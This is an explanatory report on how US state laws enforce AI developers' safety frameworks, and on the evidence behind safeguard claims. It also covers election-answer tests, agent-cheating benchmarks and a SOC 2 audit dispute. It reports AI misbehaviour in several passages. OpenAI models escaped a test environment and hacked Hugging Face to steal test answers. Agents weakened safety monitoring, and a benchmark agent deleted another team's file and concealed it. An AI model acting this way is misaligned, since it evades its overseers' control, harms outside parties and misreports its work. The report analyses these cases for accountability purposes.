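| Company must follow its framework from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
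| Whistleblower protections in the law | Yes | No | Yes, from 2027 |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2027 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait until its investigation is over. In California, the 15 days start when the company discovers the incident.

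New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million but cut them by 90% before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and far less for the leading developers. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, so a customer who relied on a framework can't sue for them.

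### Breaking a framework and misleading people about it

The laws treat breaking a framework and making misleading statements as separate violations. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. For example, it can't claim to have tested whether a model can help with biological weapons if nobody ran the tests.

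The rule doesn't apply to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. The FTC's test for deception is stricter, since a company can fail it without meaning to deceive anyone. But the exception covers only statements. If a company sincerely misreads its own framework and leaves out a safeguard, good faith may excuse its claim that it complied, but the laws contain no similar exception for the omission itself.

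### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the company released it without safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework required, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, the required measures for "large-scale internal deployment" include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

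GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company wasn't certain that the model had reached this level but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says in its introduction that the company was "activating the associated safeguards". It later acknowledges that OpenAI's monitoring of how staff used the model was asynchronous, meaning it didn't check actions before they took effect, and wouldn't be adequate for the kind of safeguards report the framework describes.

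The two sides therefore mostly agree about what OpenAI did but disagree about whether the framework required more. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it.

The Midas Project seems to have the better reading of the text. The cybersecurity requirement does not make long-range autonomy a condition. The framework has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a misalignment report if the model is High in any category. If the cybersecurity rule applied only to autonomous models, it would largely duplicate that entry. OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework's table, where the column next to the required safeguards describes the risk that a model combining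 hacking skills with long-range autonomy could compromise OpenAI's oversight. Whoever wrote the row may well have had both abilities in mind, and a court might give weight to OpenAI's explanation of the rule's purpose.

It's also unclear whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. According to the system card, testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still getting new results on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. But working for that long in a test doesn't necessarily mean the model could carry out an attack without human direction.

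OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan's July article on the dispute, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), mentioned no official finding and called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, although Nolan's February article had treated it as binding in California. An investigator would have to establish which document OpenAI had published to comply with SB 53 before deciding whether the company had broken the law.

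### The same safeguard after the Hugging Face hack

The July article followed a much more serious incident. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, escaped from a locked-down test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. They reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks a lot like long-range autonomy, so even on OpenAI's reading the misalignment safeguards should probably have been in place. The company didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about its framework, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

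Critics also argued that the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development". OpenAI could dispute this because one version of the threshold requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. In August, OpenAI said that a later model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold and that it had paused some internal work until stronger security controls were in place.

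Under the table, OpenAI could end its promised halt by writing a document, because it must stop only until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. A regulator enforcing the halt would have to decide which passage determines when it ends.

### What a state can learn without an audit

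In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, much of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own public system card. California also gets confidential documents from large developers, which must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have similar rules.

Employees may be a better source, because they can tell the state whether a safeguard was running. California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against staff who work on serious risks and report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also let them report problems anonymously within the company. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's law has no such protections. However, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can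 write further rules, so it could require more information later, for instance after an incident. Registration mainly gives a state a company's ownership and contact details, which are useful but aren't evidence about safeguards.

States still have to trust the company on the most important points. A summary can't show whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, or whether a safeguard was running between reports. None of the laws gives a state agency a routine right to inspect models or logs. A state's attorney general could seek internal records in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

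A state may even struggle to tell whether a company has released a new model. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance". Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Google first said its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then said it had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. Google may have done all the evaluations it promised, but outsiders couldn't tell. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but leaves it to the company to describe how it decides which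 modifications are substantial.

The incident-reporting requirement has gaps too. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury or meets another part of the definition. The Hugging Face hack might not have counted, since nobody reported any injuries. It would count if the models used deception to get around OpenAI's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes behavior that a test was designed to produce, but a cybersecurity test is presumably not designed to make models attack another company.

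A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to require companies to monitor models during development for incidents such as break-ins. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura warned that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if the rule eventually applied to them, but thought the monitoring might be necessary anyway.

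The public learns even less than the state, because incident reports are exempt from public records laws. California will publish a yearly summary starting in January 2027, but it will be anonymized, so a hospital choosing between two vendors won't be able to tell which had an incident.

### What Illinois's auditors must examine

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California and New York only require a developer's framework to describe how the company uses outside assessors.

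The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can restrict note-taking and make the auditor read sensitive files on company premises.

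The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied with the act's framework section and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Wang and colleagues mostly couldn't find this information in public documents when they scored the White House commitments.

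An audit could have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor would have had to decide whether the missing misalignment safeguards were a material deviation, and could have asked for the internal assessments of the model's autonomy. But the audit is annual, so it might have come months after the release, and the auditor has no power to stop a release.

The law doesn't clearly require the auditor to test whether safeguards work. If a company promises in its framework to use a filter that blocks 95% of certain requests, the auditor would have to examine that figure to judge compliance. If the company promises only "appropriate filters", the auditor might just confirm that it has some and followed its process for choosing them. Confidence in the result should also depend on how much of the system the auditor can see.

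The company must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and the state gets a redacted version too. The act exempts any unredacted copy held by state officials from public records requests, but it doesn't require the company to give them one.

### Promising less

An audit can't do much about a weak framework, and a company that must follow its framework has a reason to keep it weak. Anthropic's experience shows how this can happen.

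In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to put particular safeguards in place or pause development if a model reached a certain level of capability. It dropped the pause pledge in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy, which instead lets the company decide what to do when a model reaches that level.

This change probably didn't violate SB 53. The law lets a company weaken its framework without state approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The scaling policy may not have been the legally binding document anyway. Gallagher writes that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the scaling policy, and says it defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards. SB 53 still applies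 to the scaling policy in one respect, because its ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic couldn't, for example, tell the public that it still had the old pause rule.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the revision by saying the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher reports a different reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules had put Anthropic under enormous pressure to conclude that its models were not dangerously capable. If a test result can force a company to stop while its rivals continue, its staff have a strong incentive to doubt the result. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. Still, a less drastic consequence than stopping could make it easier to report bad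 news honestly.

Critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors wouldn't tolerate the cost. Gallagher accepts that the pressure was real, but argues that the pause rule failed because it applied only to Anthropic. On this view, governments should set minimum standards for every large developer. Pausing would then put a company at less of a disadvantage, but companies would still want their models to score below the threshold, so someone independent would also have to test them.

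A precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one, as with advertising claims. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but if a company did the same today, California's attorney general would have a much easier case against it than against one that had promised "appropriate measures for honesty".

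The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to write good technical standards. But somebody other than lawmakers or the companies could write them. Gallagher compares AI with financial accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licenses private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

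No such body exists for AI, and the existing laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal duty to publish a safety framework. If Congress overrode the state laws, companies might again be free to ignore their frameworks, unless doing so made their public statements deceptive under older consumer protection law.

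## Safeguards in deployed models: present, switched on, and covering what the claim covers

A framework can require a company to have a safeguard, but the safeguard protects people only while it is running. This matters more now because AI companies have changed their claims about their most capable models. Until the spring of 2025, they generally said that these models could not help anyone cause a catastrophe. By the end of that summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their best models might substantially help people make biological weapons, and that safeguards would prevent it.

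When the company claimed that its model could not give dangerous help, a faulty filter would have mattered little. The company now says the model may be dangerous, so the public's safety depends on whether a working filter is switched on for everyone who can reach the model.

OpenAI now makes a similar claim about hacking. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI places at its Critical level for cybersecurity and, given the right tools and access, can exploit unknown flaws in several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI released it in September 2026 with stronger restrictions, so the case for releasing it depends on those restrictions.

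### Misuse and theft

A company that makes this kind of claim has to stop people from misusing the model through its own service, including its website, apps and API, and stop thieves from copying the model's weights. These risks need separate safeguards, because even a perfect filter on the company's servers doesn't prevent theft, and even perfect security for the weights doesn't stop a customer whose dangerous request gets past the filter.

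Outsiders can test the filters by using the product, but they can't responsibly test the security by trying to steal a model. The public mostly has to rely on the company's description of its security and of the attackers it is meant to stop. In 2025, Anthropic said it was well protected against most attackers, including organized criminal groups. But its security standard excluded employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights, which could be a lot of staff. OpenAI said at the time that it had reduced the risk enough, but didn't say which attackers it could keep out.

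### What Anthropic and OpenAI have shown

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) both make this kind of case. The table combines them with other public evidence about the same models' safeguards. Its last column gives the furthest of the five stages, from "stated" to "effective", that the row's evidence supports.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Stage |
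|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Classifiers that block help with biological weapons, in public products | Users see a notice when a filter steps in | Built, and operating on those occasions |
| The same classifiers, on contractors' platforms | Anthropic found that they had not run for eleven months | Built, but not operating |
| Automated monitoring of internal use, after the fact | Anthropic describes the system, its own tests of it and its limitations | Built |
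| Isolated test environments and review of code changes | Anthropic describes them | Specified |
| Protection of model weights | Anthropic describes it, and reports one breach in which nobody took weights | Specified |
| **OpenAI** | | |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Astra responded more safely than the previous model in OpenAI's tests | Some evidence of effect, all first-party |
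| Limits on advanced hacking help | OpenAI announced which customers get access, and in what order | Specified |
| Monitoring that can stop unauthorized activity | OpenAI says it added this | Stated |
| Stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model | OpenAI says it added these | Stated |

Evidence is easiest to get when customers can see a safeguard act. Claude Fable 5, a general-use model from Anthropic, hands some biology and cybersecurity questions to a less capable model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* notes that users get an explicit notice when this happens, and that examples soon spread online. The examples prove that the filters were running on those occasions, but they can't show how many dangerous requests got through, because those requests trigger no notice.

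Anthropic also reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. Customers can use this figure to estimate how often the filters will affect them, but it isn't evidence that the filters are reliable, because the figure would be 100% if the filters never triggered.

OpenAI's best evidence is its report that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests taken from real use and from testers who tried to provoke misbehavior. A model can beat its predecessor and still fail often, so a customer would also need the failure rate. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution about its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and its findings on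 evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested).

A claim about the safeguards on a company's public products doesn't cover the models it runs internally. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face hack. That is evidence that the safeguards were well designed. But the models involved had escaped from a test environment, where those safeguards evidently weren't stopping them. OpenAI's claim may reassure its customers, but Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in, has less reason to be reassured.

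### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's report includes an unusually frank account of a safeguard that wasn't running. Anthropic first deployed models with its biological weapons classifiers in May 2025. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers checked no traffic from the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to chat with models and rate their answers, and Anthropic uses the ratings in training. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million unchecked exchanges.

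A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. During those months, the sentence "our classifiers block help with biological weapons" could have been true for every paying customer but false for 50,000 contractors. An examiner who read only the classifier's logs would have found nothing wrong, and would have had to compare them with a separate count of all conversations, including the contractors', to find the gap.

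Once Anthropic knew, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent in the affected period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to make the models misbehave.
- 62 had no such explanation.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the risk to the public. That seems reasonable given that the search covered every message, but the search has the same weakness as Pieces' review of hospital summaries, since staff would not have read any dangerous conversation that Sonnet 5 missed.

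The gap also undermined an earlier safety claim. Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off for contractors, and did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. It has since changed that report's rating from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

A second lapse came to light in April, when an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors were using its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the contractors could access Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the unauthorized access had been possible for several weeks, and the company's own monitoring hadn't flagged it.

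Anthropic looks worse after these disclosures than a competitor that has never checked its contractors' traffic, or has checked and published nothing. The Next Web found no rival that had disclosed anything comparable about its safeguards. Controls have lapsed at OpenAI too. In October 2026, it disclosed that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, which shows that a control can stop working after a company has built it.

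Vendors also change safeguards on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut Fable's biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Many of the affected users were presumably asking about lab results or symptoms, so the new filter may well be better. But the 85% figure only measures the drop in interruptions. It doesn't show whether the new filter misses dangerous requests more often than the old one did, and a test of the old filter can't show that either.

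### Who reviewed the reports

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. The Next Web reported that the trust had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic did have its Mythos 5 model review a section of the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review described the section as candid, but criticized one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and Anthropic for completely redacting an important incident.

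Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. Few human reviewers could read that much material so quickly. But the reviewer was Anthropic's own product, assessing Anthropic's account of its products, so its review can't replace an independent one.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of the February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR also saw material that Anthropic hadn't published. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR was criticizing Anthropic's argument, and the risk could still be very low.

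METR's review didn't cover the biological classifiers, so it shouldn't be expected to have found the contractor gap. A closer reading of the documents might have missed it too. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR all the text it had redacted from a pilot risk report, which lets a reviewer judge whether the company is hiding inconvenient information. But Anthropic had left the contractor platforms out of its February analysis because it hadn't thought of them. To find the gap, a reviewer would have needed a list of every route to the model and records of the traffic on each.

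### One model, several sets of safeguards

Safeguards can differ between routes to the same model by design as well as by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A test of those safeguards therefore provides little evidence about Mythos.

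OpenAI also varies Astra's safeguards by customer. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra would at launch help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws, but not with creating attacks. Trusted users in the Daybreak program would later get access to more advanced work. This is sensible, because security professionals need abilities that most people don't. But the claim "Astra blocks requests to create attacks" will then be false for Daybreak users, and preventing misuse by them will depend more on how well OpenAI vets and monitors them.

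### Claude's answers about voting

A dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections depended on which interface a test had covered. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned consultants to ask seven AI products, including Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, common election questions. The consultants took the wording of the questions from Google's suggestions for popular searches.

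Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The rate of wrong or outdated answers was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

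McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported the findings for NPR the day before the election. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of their work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers answered that, in a separate internal check, they had found Claude's API and web responses comparable.

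Anthropic's objection is plausible. An older Anthropic page about elections lists different measures for different ways of accessing Claude. Anthropic adjusts the instructions Claude gets on Anthropic's website, audits how customers use its API, and works with Amazon and Google to detect election-related harms from people who use Claude through those companies' cloud services. Auditing might catch a customer who runs a disinformation campaign, but it wouldn't correct a wrong registration deadline. If the website's instructions improve Claude's answers, a test through the API would miss the improvement.

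The researchers' reply weakens the objection, but how much depends on how many answers they compared. Suppose they compared 100 API answers with 100 web answers to other, similar questions, and found error rates of 33% and 25%. That difference could easily be chance, so they might reasonably call the results comparable even if the website's safeguards had prevented a quarter of the errors. With 2,000 answers from each, the same difference would be clear evidence that the website was better. The researchers could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing both error rates and the number of questions.

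If the two interfaces performed about equally, either the extra safeguards weren't running on the website or they ran without making the answers more accurate. Neither would help Anthropic much. If the website was much better, the result would still matter to people who use Claude through another company's app, unless that company had added its own safeguards.

In a heading in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), Anthropic states that its safeguards "pointed people to reliable sources". This claim is about where Claude sent people to check its answers, while the researchers measured whether the answers were right. The claim could be true even if a third of the answers were wrong, because a link to an official election site can appear next to an incorrect deadline.

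A separate test suggests that supplying chatbots with trusted information doesn't prevent serious errors. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships that supply their chatbots with trusted election information. But ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

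Coverage can depend on language too. Across the seven products in Gardner's report, 32% of the Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A vendor that tests its election safeguards only in English can honestly report a good result that doesn't hold for many Spanish-speaking voters.

### How often users meet the failure

NPR also ran its own test of whether chatbots would tell people whom to vote for. Its reporters posed as three New York voters, one liberal, one conservative and one independent. All five chatbots they tried refused at first. After two or three prompts, all except Google's Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates, though none did so for the independent. A tester who had posed only as the independent would have concluded that the safeguard worked on all five.

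Anthropic said that Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts, and OpenAI said that a test designed to draw out a particular response doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. OpenAI is right that the test can't show how often the chatbot recommends candidates in ordinary use. But Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time". A few failures disprove the claim that a chatbot *doesn't* recommend candidates, while checking the claim that it *rarely* does requires measuring ordinary use.

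Anthropic reported that in a sample from late September, people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts the share of all conversations that were about elections or voting at 0.51% in a one-week sample, and by Election Day this had risen to more than 5%. People were also much more likely to ask for help choosing in lesser-known contests, such as judicial races. The 0.01% figure was probably accurate for September, but it would be a poor guide to how much the safeguard mattered in early November. It also doesn't measure how often Claude refused these requests.

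### Gray Swan's tests

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, compares models from many developers on 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. The score is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating score, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least were all made by OpenAI or Anthropic.

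Differences this large are very unlikely to be luck, and they are useful to anyone choosing an agent, but they don't show which safeguard is responsible. Astra may have cheated rarely because OpenAI trained it well, because some additional control stopped it, or because it recognized that it was in a test. If training explains the whole result, Astra would still score 0.8% with OpenAI's monitoring switched off. The result therefore doesn't justify changing the monitoring's rating in the table above from "stated" to "effective". OpenAI would have to repeat the tests with one safeguard off at a time to find out what each contributes, and outsiders can't normally do that.

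An average can also hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as Astra. A company whose work resembles that one scenario should worry more than the average suggests. The title *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes the opposite kind of inference, from small tasks to dangerous ones. That concern is plausible, but the benchmark can't confirm it because it uses ordinary tasks.

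A buyer also cannot apply one model's score to the vendor's other products. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate. A claim by Google that its agents behave reliably would mean very different things for the three models.

Gray Swan has separate benchmarks for the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which measure the chance that the safeguards fail in a single attempt to get dangerous help. For biological weapons, the rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are direct evidence on whether safeguards prevent misuse, and they come from outside the companies. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

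But a failure rate for one attempt doesn't measure whether a company would notice the person responsible and suspend the account. It also applies only to the version Gray Swan tested. OpenAI's September system card is for GPT-6 Astra, while these results are for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

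## Delve and the SOC 2 report: when the certificate is itself in doubt

Most companies that buy AI products can't run tests like Gray Swan's, so they ask the vendor for a report by someone who has examined its controls. In the US this is usually a SOC 2 report, an accountant's opinion on the vendor's data controls. Delve's software helps startups get these reports. In March 2026, former customers alleged that Delve had been writing the accountants' conclusions before any accountant saw the evidence.

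### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the standards for SOC reports. Only a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue one. A SOC 2 report combines the vendor's account of itself with the auditor's findings:

| Part | Who is responsible | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | Auditor | The opinion, and the dates and criteria it covers |
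| Management's assertion | Vendor | A signed statement that the description is accurate and the controls meet the criteria |
| System description | Vendor | The product, its suppliers and the safeguards around it |
| Controls, tests and results | Vendor lists the controls; auditor designs the tests and writes the results | What the auditor did to check each control, and what went wrong |
| Other information (optional) | Vendor | For example, its reply to problems the auditor found |

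The auditor measures the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which have five categories. Security covers protection against unauthorized access, and availability covers whether the system is up when customers need it. Processing integrity covers whether the system processes data completely and accurately. Confidentiality covers the handling of secret business information, and privacy covers the handling of personal data. Security is included by default, and the vendor decides whether to add the others.

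The SOC 2 criteria mostly set aims, such as limiting access to authorized people, and each vendor chooses its own controls to meet them. One company might issue physical security keys while another relies on passwords and a phone app. A buyer who knows only that a vendor "has SOC 2" doesn't know which categories the audit covered or which controls the auditor tested.

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they operated throughout a period, often three months to a year. Suppose a vendor promises to remove employees' access on the day they leave. For a Type 1 report, the auditor could read the procedure and check the system's setup. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might pick 10 of the 40 people who left that year and check when each account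 closed. If two accounts stayed open for a week, the report should list this as an exception, though the auditor may still give a favorable opinion overall.

A SOC 2 report is an attestation, an independent practitioner's signed opinion on a statement by the company under examination. It doesn't certify that the company meets a standard, unlike a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Vendors often write "SOC 2 certified" or "SOC 2 compliant" anyway, though Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* points out that SOC 2 examinations never use the word "compliance". The wording matters because a buyer who thinks of SOC 2 as an exam the vendor has passed has little reason to open the report and look for exceptions.

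### What the former customers alleged

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023. It raised $32 million in July 2025 at a $300 million valuation, and told Inc. in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers. These included AI startups and, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), companies that handle Americans' health data. Delve's main selling point was that AI could get a company through the SOC 2 process in days.

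In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed a few hundred Delve customers to say that a company spreadsheet with links to their confidential draft reports had been open to the public. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, blamed human error and assured customers that their reports were valid. Some were unconvinced and compared notes. One of them, under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), published the results in *Delve*, alleging that the company "fakes compliance" and that the audit firms it recommended signed whatever they received.

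The most serious allegation is that the auditor's conclusions were written before an auditor could have examined the customer's system. According to DeepDelver, some of the leaked drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and favorable opinion, but still had blanks where the customer was supposed to describe its system.

DeepDelver also accused Delve of inventing evidence. Delve's software supplied ready-made board minutes, and DeepDelver's employer adopted them for a meeting that never took place. The employer had forgotten to enroll some staff before the observation period began. DeepDelver says Delve told the employer not to worry, then marked those employees' training, background checks and laptop security as complete.

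According to the post, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about security software on laptops. That sentence belongs to the system description, where customers often start from a template. The figure is widely repeated as if it meant that the reports had the same text throughout, and WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post from a company that sells whistleblowing software, calls them "near-identical". The files also include test documents filled with entries like "sdf", so there were fewer than 494 customers.

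The 259 drafts of Type 2 reports are better evidence, because in those DeepDelver found that the auditor's tests and results were identical too. According to every draft, the auditor couldn't test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. If 200 different companies were involved, and each had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for the period, the chance that none lost a customer would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. Every draft was also missing the same verb in a sentence about security incidents, and the result for cybersecurity insurance didn't mention insurance.

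These were drafts, so the auditors could have corrected them. DeepDelver compared drafts with the final reports that some customers had published, and says that only the auditor's digital signature was new. An auditor might test everything at one company and find nothing to change, but this is very hard to believe of hundreds of companies.

The last main allegation concerns trust pages, the public web pages where companies list their security measures. DeepDelver collected 322 pages that Delve hosted for SOC 2 customers and found the same 51 measures on 321 of them. This doesn't prove that any measures were missing, since companies can adopt the same list and carry it out. But DeepDelver says the employer's page was complete before anyone there had done any work. According to DeepDelver, the page listed a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a system, and exercises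 in recovering lost data, though the company had done neither.

DeepDelver knows this firsthand only about the employer, and heard similar accounts from the other customers who helped. The claim that every Delve customer misled the public in this way is an inference from the identical lists. DeepDelver also admits that the employer adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when Delve's software gave a prospective buyer false answers about security. People rarely invent such embarrassing things about themselves, so the admissions make this part more believable. They also mean that both Delve and the employer misled buyers.

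### Delve's denials

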